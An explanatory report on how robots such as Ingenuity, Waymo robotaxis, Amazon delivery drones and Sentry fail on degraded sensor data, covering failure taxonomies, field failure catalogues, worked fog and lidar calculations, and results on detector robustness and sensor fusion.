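# How robots fail on imperfect sensor data in real environments, and how the failures are investigated

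## How a robot turns sensor readings into action, and what counts as a failure

Robots such as robotaxis, delivery drones, underwater vehicles and manipulator arms act on sensor readings that are noisy and incomplete. Software uses the readings to estimate the robot's surroundings, chooses an action and commands the motors, often many times a second. Engineers increasingly train parts of this software on data instead of writing them by hand. A failure can start at any point in this process, and investigators usually work backwards from a visible result, such as a crash or a strange manoeuvre.

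NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity took off on Mars on 18 January 2024 for its 72nd flight, a short vertical hop. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took photographs and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. At around 20 seconds, its navigation software could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was back on the surface and out of contact. Images received six days later showed severe damage to the rotor blades. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers think the most likely cause was that smooth sand ripples gave the downward-looking camera too little texture to track, so the velocity estimates went wrong and the helicopter landed hard with too much sideways speed.

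### What the sensors measure

Ingenuity carried three kinds of flight sensor. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues, 2025) lists a navigation camera that took 30 images a second, an altimeter that measured the distance to the ground 50 times a second, and a pair of inertial units that measured acceleration 1,600 times and rotation 3,200 times a second. None of them measured speed over the ground, which a safe landing depends on, so the software had to infer it.

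A camera records how much light arrives from each direction but not distance, so a small object nearby and a large one far off can produce the same image. When a camera looks down from a moving aircraft, motion appears as a shift in pixels, and converting pixels into metres takes a height reading and an assumption about the shape of the ground. Detecting the shift also requires visible texture on the ground. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes the same difficulty for wheeled robots on Mars. At Meridiani Planum, where the rover Opportunity drove, visual texture was nearly impossible to find in places, and on the 235th Martian day of the rover mission camera-based motion estimation failed completely for lack of it.

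Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. The distance is $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the round-trip time, so a wall 30 metres away returns an echo after 0.2 microseconds. This produces a cloud of points that are precise in distance but sparse at long range. Each point marks whatever reflected the pulse, which may be a raindrop. Radar works the same way with radio waves. It also measures speed along the line of sight, because an approaching or receding object shifts the frequency of the echo. Radar works well in fog and darkness, but it measures direction only coarsely, and a car that crosses at right angles to the beam produces almost no frequency shift.

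Light and radio waves fade quickly under water, so vehicles there rely heavily on sonar, which times echoes of sound. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo from 75 metres away takes a tenth of a second to return, long enough for the vehicle to have moved. Echoes that bounce off the seabed or the surface can also arrive late and be mistaken for objects that do not exist.

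Inertial sensors measure only the robot's own motion. Software adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position, so small errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer bias $b$ produces a velocity error of $bt$ and a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$ after time $t$. For example, an uncorrected bias of 0.05 metres per second squared would produce a velocity error of 0.6 metres per second after 12 seconds, roughly the time between Ingenuity's loss of ground features and its touchdown. The helicopter was designed for a horizontal landing speed of no more than about 0.5 metres per second, according to figures in SpaceNews. For this reason, Ingenuity's software continuously estimated its accelerometer and gyroscope biases alongside position and velocity, as *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020* (2024) notes. Correcting those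 estimates required camera data, because inertial data alone could not supply the correction.

### From a camera image to a motor command

Perception is the software that turns sensor readings into estimates of objects, surfaces and the robot's own position. On the helicopter Ingenuity, this software picked out distinctive points in images of the ground. It used some images as reference frames, whose points became temporary landmarks. It then searched for the same points in the images that followed and used their displacement to calculate how the helicopter had moved. When too few points matched, or the points bunched together, it started again with a new reference frame.

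A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, combined this result with the altimeter and inertial data. For a single quantity the filter computes

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

Here $x_{\text{pred}}$ is the value the filter expects from earlier data, $z$ is the new measurement, $P$ is the assumed variance of the error in the prediction, and $R$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the measurement. A noisy sensor has a large $R$, so its measurements move the estimate only a little. But because the filter relies on an assumed $R$, it gives a bad measurement the same weight as a good one when the error is one that $R$ does not cover, such as a false match between two patches of similar sand.

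Tracking links detections over time, so the software treats a shape in one image and a shape in the next as the same thing. Ingenuity had to track only points on the ground. A robotaxi tracks cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and must keep track of them when something blocks its view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises a filing about a crash on 8 May 2026, in which a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at an officer's hand signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car rolled forward and collided with another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline. Neither account establishes whether the tracker lost the officer or a later stage dropped the instruction.

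Prediction estimates what will happen next. Ingenuity's software predicted only the helicopter's own state a few steps ahead. On a road, the harder part is predicting what other people will do, which no sensor measures.

The robot then chooses an action using its policy, the rule that maps what it perceives to what it does. Engineers may write the policy or train it. Ingenuity had little to decide, because its operators on Earth sent waypoints in advance. A robotaxi decides as it drives, and it can make a bad decision even when its information is good. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes an empty robotaxi that met a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going.

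Control turns the chosen action into motor commands. Ingenuity's controller compared the estimated state with the planned path and adjusted the pitch of the rotor blades. Roumage and colleagues put the time between sensing and response at about 10 milliseconds. Such a controller corrects only the deviations that appear in the estimate. If the estimated sideways speed is zero while the helicopter is drifting at two metres a second, the controller does not correct the drift.

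Many robots have a run-time monitor, software that watches for signs of untrustworthy output, and a fallback for when it finds them. On Ingenuity's Flight 71, SpaceNews reports, trouble with the camera navigation triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres a second, five times the design value, and apparently survived. An emergency landing still needs a velocity estimate, and velocity was the quantity in doubt. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone also depends on its sensors in an emergency, since its "safe contingent landing" uses onboard perception to look for a clear spot, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. People can serve as the fallback where communication is fast enough. Robotaxi companies, for example, employ remote assistance staff, who answer a vehicle's questions without driving it. Ingenuity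 could not get such help during a flight, because signals between Earth and Mars take at least five minutes and Flight 72, for instance, lasted about half a minute.

### Separate modules or one network

Ingenuity's navigation ran on feature matching, fixed thresholds and a filter, and nothing in the account by Roumage and colleagues suggests that it used a trained model. Newer robots differ mostly in how many of the stages are learned. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that automated vehicles depend on learned models for perception and prediction. Planning and control are learned less consistently, but *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) surveys robots that learn these stages too, often by trial and error in simulation.

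Sinha and colleagues describe two imagined robots at opposite ends of the range of designs. A delivery drone has a modular design, with separate software for perception, prediction, planning and low-level control, several parts of which are learned. A household robot arm has an end-to-end design, in which one network turns sensor readings into movements. The drone has to satisfy regulators and make decisions that people can explain, which favours modules. The arm has to fold laundry, wash dishes and pick up rubbish, and it is hard to specify in advance which intermediate facts all of those tasks will need.

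Modular software is easier to investigate than an end-to-end network because it produces named intermediate results, such as a list of objects, a velocity and a planned path. An investigator who has ground truth, meaning the best available record of what was really there, can check each result in turn and find the first one that is wrong. An end-to-end network has no labelled "pedestrian" or "velocity" to check unless its designers added such outputs. However, modular software can lose information, because each module passes on only what its interface allows. For example, a detector that reports "no pedestrian" may have estimated a 40 per cent chance that one was there, which the planner could have used.

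Dividing a robot's software into modules does not guarantee that investigators can trace a failure to one of them. In June 2026 Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards, which is a wrong choice of action, "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception error. This wording leaves open how often each occurred.

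### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a defect or disturbance. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is the wrong behaviour that an outside observer sees.

A flight test in June 2019 shows how a fault can lead to an error and then a failure. The Aurora PAV, an experimental aircraft with eight lift motors, was landing under its autopilot, which used a vibration threshold to detect contact with the ground. Engineers had set the threshold from earlier measurements. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft shook harder than it had in those measurements. This vibration was the fault, in the sense of a disturbance. The error was that the autopilot then switched to "ground" mode while the aircraft was still in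 the air. It reduced rotor speed, and the failure followed when the aircraft lost lift and was substantially damaged.

An error does not always lead to a failure. Ingenuity's navigation was already having trouble on Flight 70, but the flight ended without an accident. In other cases, accounts agree on the failure and the error but not on the fault behind them. In December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone on a test flight in Oregon cut power to its six propellers 66 metres above the ground, and a second did the same four minutes later at about 56 metres. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting on NTSB documents, traces both crashes to faulty lidar readings that led the software to register a landing. It adds that an update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain. FLYING also reports the false "landed"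 state, but says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

The labels also depend on what the observer counts as the system. A wrong distance reading is a failure if the system is the lidar, but a fault if the system is the landing software that receives the reading.

### How a robot can fail with nothing broken

In the Aurora accident, the threshold worked as its designers had set it, but conditions went outside the range they had measured, and the NTSB's probable cause does not include a broken part. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), defines terms for this situation. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design that leads to unsafe behaviour even though every component works as built. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun or a flooded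 lane, that turns the insufficiency into a failure. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as hardware failures and software bugs. The software vendor itemis describes the two standards as complementary.

ISO 21448 distinguishes between insufficient specification and insufficient performance. A specification is insufficient when the designers asked for the wrong behaviour or left out a case. Performance is insufficient when the technology does not meet an adequate specification. The flooded road incident looks like a specification problem, since the robotaxi detected the water but lacked an adequate response, although Waymo does not classify it in its filing. A detector that misses some construction zones would be a performance problem.

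These terms come from road vehicles, but they fit Ingenuity's crash well. The insufficiency was a navigation method that needed textured, fairly flat ground. The triggering condition was a field of smooth and possibly steep sand ripples, terrain that, in NASA's words, the navigation system "was not designed for". The electronics, battery and sensors all still worked after the crash. However, the investigators could not rule out that fatigue, or unnoticed damage from the previous hard landing, broke the rotor blades just before touchdown. If so, the crash involved both an insufficiency and a real defect.

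### The conditions a robot is approved for

Designers cannot remove every insufficiency, so they also restrict where the robot works. The operational design domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a robot is approved to operate. After the April flood, Waymo narrowed this domain before it had a permanent software fix. NHTSA's recall report, which covers 3,791 vehicles, lists new weather-related controls and map changes that keep the cars off fast roads when flood risk is high. The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 the company stopped operating on all US freeways while it worked on how its cars respond to closed lanes.

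Defining a robot's operating domain helps only if a person or software notices when the robot has left it. Ingenuity's builders planned for five flights over pebbly, level ground. The helicopter flew 72 times, and its operators knew the terrain had changed when they flew it over the sand ripples.

Learned software adds an unwritten limit, set by its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those in the training data, although Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed test for "unlike". A robotaxi can be on an approved street, in approved weather, and still encounter an object that was absent from its training data. Sinha and colleagues add that even without any shift, a model may do badly on inputs that were rare in training.

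## Classes of robot failure and how often each is reported

Robotics researchers have collected failures from real use and sorted them into classes, partly to learn which kinds occur most often. Some sort by the component that failed, others by cause, by conditions and effect, or by what the user saw. The sorting method changes the counts, because the same crash can be classed as a sensor problem in one catalogue and an owner's mistake in another.

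### Ways of sorting failures

*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), a thesis at the University of South Florida, separated the physical failures of ground robots from human ones. A physical failure occurs in a part of the robot, such as its sensors, power supply, control system or effectors (the parts that act on its surroundings). Human failures include slips, where a person attempts the right action but does it wrong, and mistakes, where the person chooses the wrong action. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), which covers unmanned ground vehicles, also labelled failures by their impact on the task and by whether a crew could repair them on site. Sorting failures by component suits a repair crew, but it works poorly when a robot fails even though every part works, as Ingenuity may have done over the sand ripples.

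Other schemes sort failures by cause. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviews research on failures from the point of view of operators, users and bystanders. It separates technical failures, in hardware or software, from interaction failures, which arise between the robot and people or its environment. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) sorts failures by whether they come from hardware, software, the environment or human error.

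Thierauf and Scheutz then add the conditions and effect of a failure. They want robots to reason about their own failures, which requires knowing when a problem occurs as well as which part is involved. The conditions cover whether the problem is constant or intermittent, which state of the robot or its surroundings it accompanies, and whether that state causes it or merely coincides with it. For example, a sensor that always stops halfway through a dive might seem to fail because of depth, when in fact someone has set it to switch off after a certain time. The effect is "abortive" if the mission ends, "deviative" if the robot departs from the expected behaviour, and "degradative" if the harm does not yet show in the robot's behaviour.

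The 510th dive of Sentry, a deep-sea survey robot operated from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the US, illustrates the scheme. Sentry carried a methane sensor on the outside of its hull, which created lopsided drag and made it hard for the vehicle to hold its course above 0.6 metres a second. It covered all the planned altitudes, but its survey lines wandered, so the effect was deviative. The condition was travel above 0.6 metres a second. The cause is open to argument, since the sensor was not broken and someone had chosen to mount it there. The crew did not need to settle the cause before planning to keep later surveys at or below that speed.

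Classes based on what people see need no diagnosis. Honig, Bartal and colleagues (2022), in *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures*, grouped complaints into 12 types, such as "task completion", "user effort" and "safety". They had first tried an existing scheme that separates design, system, expectation and user failures, but customers rarely gave enough information to tell these apart. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a water bottle in a bin. The study classed the arm's failures as slips, mistakes and lapses. Unknown to the viewers, a person was driving the arm by remote control, so the classes described staged behaviour and not any fault in the robot. Carlson also uses the terms "slips" and "mistakes", but for errors made by people.

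Some incidents fit none of these schemes well. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* used a working object detector instead of scripting its errors, and some of the failures arose because curious participants tested what the robot could do. These failures came from the person and the robot together, but existing schemes often assume a single source.

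### What the field catalogues contain

Carlson gathered 44 examples of failure from 13 studies of ground robots in urban search and rescue and urban military operations. Effectors and control systems were the most common sources of physical failure, and slips outnumbered mistakes among the human failures. She also listed weak wireless links and parts designed and tested for too narrow a range of conditions. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counted as a failure.

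The 44 cases were selected as representative examples, so they are better evidence of the range of failures than of their frequency. The underlying studies differ on which class of failure is most common. Carlson and Murphy report one study in which effectors caused 50 per cent of failures and another in which the control system caused 54 per cent. Their earlier paper, *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (2003), covered 13 robots over two years. It attributed 42 per cent of failures to the platform and 29 per cent to the control system, and reported an average of 8 hours between failures.

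Thierauf and Scheutz used the reports that Sentry's crew writes after each dive. They covered dives 300 to 750, which totalled about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres. Of 445 dives reviewed, 253 had no issues, 168 departed from the plan but still completed the mission, and 24 ended early. While 43 per cent of dives had at least one "failure event", 95 per cent met their main scientific goals. Roughly one dive was affected for every 28 hours of deployment. This figure is not comparable with Carlson's 6 to 20 hours, because a dive with several problems counts once, and a change of plan due to bad weather counts as a failure event.

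Thierauf and Scheutz call hardware the most common failure mode on Sentry, but add that no single cause accounts for a majority. They publish no count for any cause, and the table they cite for the distribution of causes contains only the mission outcomes. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two large language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, assigned the classes from the reports. The models agreed on 264 of 387 multi-step classifications (68 per cent), and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. They reviewed only those 123, so they could have missed an error that both models made.

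The largest collection of complaints comes from homes. Honig and colleagues read 10,072 Amazon reviews of robot vacuum cleaners, pool cleaners, grill cleaners and lawnmowers, 8,306 of them about vacuum cleaners. They counted as a failure anything that a customer saw as less than ideal, normal or correct, including an unattractive colour or a high price. They found failures in 4,549 reviews (45 per cent) and identified 119 recurring problems. Of these reviews, 74 per cent mentioned a technical failure, 49 per cent an interaction failure and 37 per cent a service failure, and some mentioned more than one kind. The most common types were failure to complete the task, poor robustness (for example, a robot that no longer turns on) and excessive effort for the user.

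Of these collections, Defects4DeepNav, a catalogue presented in 2025, deals most directly with learned software. It contains over 100 failures of a commercial open-source robot that navigates with a learned component, including failures from each of 15 navigation components. It includes full sensor data from failing and normal runs, so other researchers can examine what the robot received as well as what it did. Its developers sought a diverse set of failures for testing analysis tools, so the number of entries for each component is a poor guide to how often that component fails in ordinary use.

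A fifth set of counts comes from the logs of Lindsey, a museum guide robot. Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, in *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, report 11,325 failures between January 2019 and October 2022. The largest class, with 5,194 entries, was visitors choosing to stop an interaction before it finished. The next largest were bumper contacts, with 3,525 entries, and cases in which the robot was stuck near obstacles and could not plan a path, with 1,631. Only 121 entries were localisation failures, in which the software could not establish where the robot was.

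### One fall down the stairs under two schemes

Some owners of a robot vacuum cleaner found that it would not clean dark carpets. Honig and colleagues trace this to an oversensitive algorithm that was meant to detect drops such as staircases but mistook dark carpet for one. Some customers taped over the relevant sensors, which let the robots clean the carpets but often caused other problems, including collisions with obstacles and falls down stairs.

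Honig and colleagues classify such a fall by its sources, which can form a chain. They record three failures here: a design failure (the manufacturer's oversensitive algorithm), an intentional user failure (the owner's tape), and a technical failure of the robot (the fall itself).

Thierauf and Scheutz's labelling procedure requires a single cause for each failure, but a labeller could defensibly attribute this one to software because of the algorithm, hardware because of the blocked sensor, or the environment because of the dark carpet. A human cause is also defensible because of the tape, although the instructions to the language models define that class as a human mistake, and the owner applied the tape on purpose. The totals for each class therefore depend on which cause the labeller picks.

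The two schemes also classify environmental problems differently. Honig and colleagues attribute failures to the service provider, the user or the robot, and have no separate category for the environment. They treat poor lighting, wet grass and difficult floors as conditions that the designers failed to allow for. The carpet is therefore an outside disruption under one scheme and the manufacturer's responsibility under the other. ISO 21448 doesn't require this choice, because it records both a functional insufficiency in the drop detector and the dark carpet as the triggering condition.

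### Why the counts cannot be added together

The collections differ in what counts as one entry, in who reports it and in how much robot use lies behind it.

| Catalogue | One entry | Who or what reports | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson | A representative failure | Earlier field studies | Varies by study |
| Thierauf and Scheutz | A dive that departed from plan | The vehicle's crew | About 5,400 hours |
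| Honig and colleagues | A review that describes a failure | Customers who choose to write | Unknown |
| Defects4DeepNav | A failure chosen to add variety | Researchers | No basis for a rate |
| Del Duchetto and colleagues | A logged event | The robot's software | Over 446 days and 1,300 km |

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which is measured in hours, kilometres or tasks. Reviews cannot be used to calculate one, because nobody knows how many hours the reviewed robots ran or how many trouble-free robots belong to people who never wrote a review. Although 45 per cent of reviews mention a failure, the share of robots that failed is therefore unknown.

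Lindsey's operating time is known, but its failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. It logged about 25 failures per day of operation, or about 13 excluding cases where visitors stopped an interaction or walked away. Both figures are approximate because the count of operating days starts in 2018 and the failure log starts in 2019.

Reporting bias also distorts the ranking of classes. If $N_k$ failures of class $k$ occur and each has a probability $r_k$ of being reported, that class makes up a share

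$$s_k = \frac{N_k r_k}{\sum_j N_j r_j}$$

of the catalogue. Suppose a group of vacuum cleaners breaks down 100 times and misses a patch of floor 1,000 times. If owners report half of the breakdowns and one in twenty of the missed patches, the catalogue receives 50 reports of each. The two problems look equally common although one occurred ten times as often.

Honig and colleagues give reasons to expect large differences in reporting. They cite survey figures showing that 38 per cent of people never review products, and research showing that people with strong opinions of a product are more likely to review it. They also cite research estimating that 16 to 33 per cent of reviews are fake. Customers must also notice a failure and recognise it as one. However, 24 per cent of the five-star reviews described failures, so the reports do not come only from angry customers.

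Routine records remove some of these biases and introduce others. Sentry's crew writes a report after every dive, including the successful ones, but the narrative contains what the crew considers useful to later users. Lindsey's software can log only the failures it detects. It may miss a localisation failure if it assigns high confidence to a wrong position, so the 121 logged cases are probably an undercount. Mandatory crash reports for automated road vehicles leave companies less choice about what to disclose, but they omit failures that do not end in a reportable crash.

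Pooling studies can also mean counting the same failures twice. The 2005 review by Carlson and Murphy includes a study of 13 robots over two years, which appears to be the one they published in 2003.

### How much of this concerns learned software

Very little of the published field data separates failures of trained models from other failures. Carlson's examples date from 2004 or earlier, and her main findings concern effectors, control systems, wireless links and human operators. Her scheme has no class for trained models, so an investigator using it today would probably have to record a misclassified pedestrian as a sensor or control system failure, alongside quite different problems.

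The software problems Thierauf and Scheutz describe on Sentry are ordinary programming and configuration errors. Duplicate processes kept critical sensor data from reaching the navigation system, and other software crashed or misread text. Human problems included survey points that did not match the places of interest. The catalogue is useful for studying sensor loss and recovery, but it offers almost no evidence about learned perception because none of its examples involves a model trained on data.

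Many of the failures in customer reviews could come from learned software without being identifiable as such. An owner who sees a vacuum cleaner miss a corner cannot tell whether the cause is a trained model, a hand-written rule or a worn wheel. Honig and colleagues report that they attributed more of the problems to software than to hardware, but they did not formally sort individual failures this way, and they give no figure for learned components. They also suspect that hardware failures matter more to customers, partly because repairs are difficult and expensive. Lindsey's log has a similar gap, because it records a bumper contact the same way whether the sensors missed an obstacle, the robot chose a poor path or a visitor stepped in front of it.

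Defects4DeepNav is the exception, since its robot depends on a learned component to navigate. Its entries cover 15 components, though, so "over 100 failures" is not a count of the learned model's mistakes. None of the five collections can be used to estimate what share of robot failures learned software causes. Hardware failures are prominent in the older catalogues, but this is weak evidence that learned software is reliable, because their robots may have used little of it.

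### Classes by stage

For failures that involve sensor data, it is more useful to sort by the stage at which something first goes wrong between the sensor and the robot's motion. An incident can involve several stages, so an investigator should record an error at each stage where the evidence shows one, instead of choosing a single cause. Broken motors, lost radio links and operator mistakes still need their own labels, since they can produce the same visible behaviour. The stages give six classes:

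- **Degraded sensor readings.** The data is missing or wrong when it reaches the software. Sentry had gaps in its navigation when sensors were out of range.
- **Gaps and errors in the training data.** A model learns from examples that are missing, unrepresentative or wrongly labelled. An owner or operator sees only the resulting behaviour, and none of the catalogues has a class for the defect itself.
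- **Environments that differ from the training data.** This class covers distribution shift. The mower that struggles on wet grass is a similar problem, whether or not its software is learned.
- **Errors that grow in the control loop.** The robot's own movement changes its next readings and can make a small error larger.
- **Wrong tracking, prediction or choice of action.** The robot loses track of an object, misjudges what will happen next or chooses badly. Some vacuum cleaners kept returning to places that had already caused them trouble.
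- **Failed detection or fallback.** The robot misses a problem, raises a false alarm or responds in a way that does not help. The vacuum cleaner's drop detector raised false alarms on dark carpet and, once an owner had taped over its sensors, could miss a real staircase.

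## Degraded sensor readings

A sensor reading can go wrong before any software interprets it. Fog may scatter the light on its way to the sensor, dirt may cover the lens, or the data may arrive with the wrong timestamp. The sensor often keeps producing numbers in the usual format. The perception software then misses an object, detects one that does not exist, or miscalculates a distance or the robot's own position.

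### How conditions corrupt a reading

Glare removes contrast from a camera image. Each pixel measures light only up to a maximum. Low sun can push a whole patch of pixels to that maximum, so a white lorry and the bright sky behind it produce the same value. A detector that has learned to find vehicles by their outlines may then miss the lorry. A shorter exposure recovers detail in the bright patch but darkens the rest of the image, which may hide a pedestrian standing in shadow.

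Fog scatters light out of the path between an object and the sensor, and scatters other light into it. In a camera image, distant objects fade into an even grey. A lidar receives a weaker echo from the object and an early echo from the droplets, so the software can miss a distant car and report a phantom obstacle nearby. Airborne dust has similar effects, and drones and off-road vehicles often raise their own.

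Rain produces early lidar echoes. It also forms a film on the road that acts like a mirror, so a lidar pulse that hits it at a shallow angle bounces away from the sensor and leaves a hole in the measured surface. Drops on a camera lens bend the light and smear part of the image.

Dirt on a lens blocks the same part of every image. A cyclist who passes behind the dirty patch disappears and reappears, and the tracker may count two cyclists. Dirt can also cause errors when a robot measures its own motion from images. The edges of a smudge stay still in the image while the ground moves past, so software that tracks those edges as landmarks underestimates the robot's speed.

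Motion blur occurs when the view shifts while the camera is collecting light. For a turning camera, the smear in pixels is roughly the focal length in pixels times the turning rate in radians per second times the exposure time in seconds. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a turning rate of 30 degrees per second and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the smear is about 5 pixels. That is about as wide as the image of a pedestrian half a metre wide and 100 metres away.

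A sensor is miscalibrated when the software has the wrong position or angle for it, perhaps after a knock or a repair. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres to the side. This can make a parked car appear to be in the robot's lane. The software can also match a pedestrian in the camera image with lidar points from the wall behind, and so give the pedestrian the wall's distance.

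Wrong time stamps make a moving robot misjudge where objects are. A robotaxi at 25 metres a second travels 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so if a reading is a tenth of a second older than its time stamp, the robotaxi places every fixed object 2.5 metres from its true position.

### A worked example in fog

Visibility has a standard definition, the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the horizon falls to about 2 per cent. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, as $e^{-\beta x}$, so a visibility $V$ gives an attenuation of

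$$\beta = \frac{3.912}{V}$$

When visibility in fog is 100 metres, the extinction coefficient $\beta$ is about 0.039 per metre. Lidar light must travel to an object and back, so for an object 50 metres away it crosses 100 metres of fog, which transmits $e^{-3.912}$, or about 2 per cent, of the light.

The echo also weakens with the square of the distance $R$, even in clear air. The received power is proportional to $e^{-2\beta R}/R^2$. If a lidar can just detect a certain object at a distance $R_0$ in clear air, its range $R$ in fog therefore satisfies

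$$R\,e^{\beta R} = R_0$$

For an object that the lidar can just detect at 200 metres in clear air, the range in this fog is about 41 metres.

A vehicle at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) that reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs

$$25 \times 0.5 + \frac{25^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 65 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If it first detects a stationary object at 41 metres, it hits the object at about 17 metres a second. To stop in time it would have had to drive at no more than about 19 metres a second.

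These figures assume uniform fog and ignore false echoes from droplets. They also show why a lidar does not always outperform a camera. The lidar's pulse crosses the fog twice, but daylight reflected from the object crosses it only once, so at 50 metres the camera still has about 14 per cent of the original contrast. At night, if only the vehicle's headlights light the scene, the light reaching the camera also crosses twice and the camera loses this advantage.

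The software must also detect that the lidar's range has shrunk. Beyond 41 metres the lidar gets no echo from the object, just as it gets none from empty space, so a planner that treats a missing echo as empty space will not slow down.

### How much accuracy learned detectors lose

Researchers measure these effects by artificially corrupting clean recordings and running trained object detectors on the result. They still usually start with a test set published in 2023, which has 27 types of corruption affecting camera data, lidar data or both. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses these types and averages results over five levels of severity. The test set's recordings come from two road-driving datasets. The larger, nuScenes, has 150 validation scenes recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar, with labels for 10 classes of object. Researchers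 use the same tests for detectors that rely on cameras only, lidar only, or both.

The main score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when the detector reports false ones. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports results for a camera-lidar detector on 20 types of corruption in nuScenes-C, the corrupted version of nuScenes. The detector's score fell from 74.9 on clean data to an average of 68.5, a loss of about 9 per cent. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports a similar loss for another camera-lidar detector, from 69.75 to 63.07, though the drop in bad weather was less than 3 points. In both cases the developers tested their own model.

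Scores differ widely between types of corruption, which the averages do not show. *MambaFusion* kept at least 99 per cent of its clean score when the test removed some lidar points or added interference. It did much worse when the test disturbed motion compensation, the step that corrects lidar points for the vehicle's movement during a scan. Its lead over an older detector, RoboFusion, was 9.1 points, or 21.7 per cent, in that test, which implies that MambaFusion scored only about 51. An error in the estimate of where the vehicle was during a scan can therefore lower the score far more than the loss of some lidar points.

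*MSC-Bench* (2025) compared six published detectors that combine cameras and lidar on corrupted sensor data. Most corruptions reduced performance steadily as severity increased. Fog and time misalignment between the sensors, however, had little effect at severity levels 1 and 2, then caused a steep drop at level 3, so a developer who tested only the milder levels would have missed the drop. The detectors' scores on clean data poorly predicted their performance on corrupted data.

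This evidence comes only from road vehicles, and software-generated fog may differ from real fog. The tests also run in an open loop, so the detector's output does not change what the vehicle does or senses next. An mAP score does not measure whether a vehicle would have stopped in time, since missing a car at 10 metres can count the same as missing one at 40.

### How combining sensors helps, and how it fails

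Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. A standard method, based on the same principle as Ingenuity's Kalman filter, weights each reading by $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is its assumed standard error. If the errors are independent, the weighted average is more precise than any single reading. Fusion can also provide information that one sensor alone would miss. A camera can identify a traffic light's colour, which a lidar cannot, and a lidar can measure distance on an unlit road.

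The same weighting can favour the wrong sensor. Suppose a camera correctly puts a car at 50 metres, with an assumed error of 3 metres, while a lidar picks up road spray at 20 metres, with an assumed error of 0.1 metres. The combined estimate is 20.03 metres. The lidar is precise about distance, but it has measured the distance to the spray instead of the car, and the assumed error does not cover that mistake. Engineers can add a check that rejects readings which disagree too strongly, but with only two sensors, the check can detect a conflict without identifying which sensor is wrong.

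Fusion also helps less when the sensors share a weakness. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 object in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same object 1 time in 10,000. If instead fog is present 2 per cent of the time, and each sensor misses 40 per cent of objects in fog and 0.2 per cent otherwise, each still misses about 1 in 100 overall, but both miss the same object about 32 times in 10,000. A safety calculation that multiplied the two overall rates would underestimate these joint misses by a factor of about 32. Snow has a comparable effect in the benchmark. *MambaFusion* scored 1.9 points below RoboFusion in snow, which MambaFusion's developers attribute to snow degrading both sensors at once.

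Many newer detectors learn how to combine sensors instead of using a fixed formula. They convert camera and lidar data into a shared overhead map, and one network detects objects in it. According to *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), this design performs substantially worse when either sensor's data is missing, corrupted or noisy. A likely reason is that training mostly on data from two working sensors does little to teach the network to detect objects with only one.

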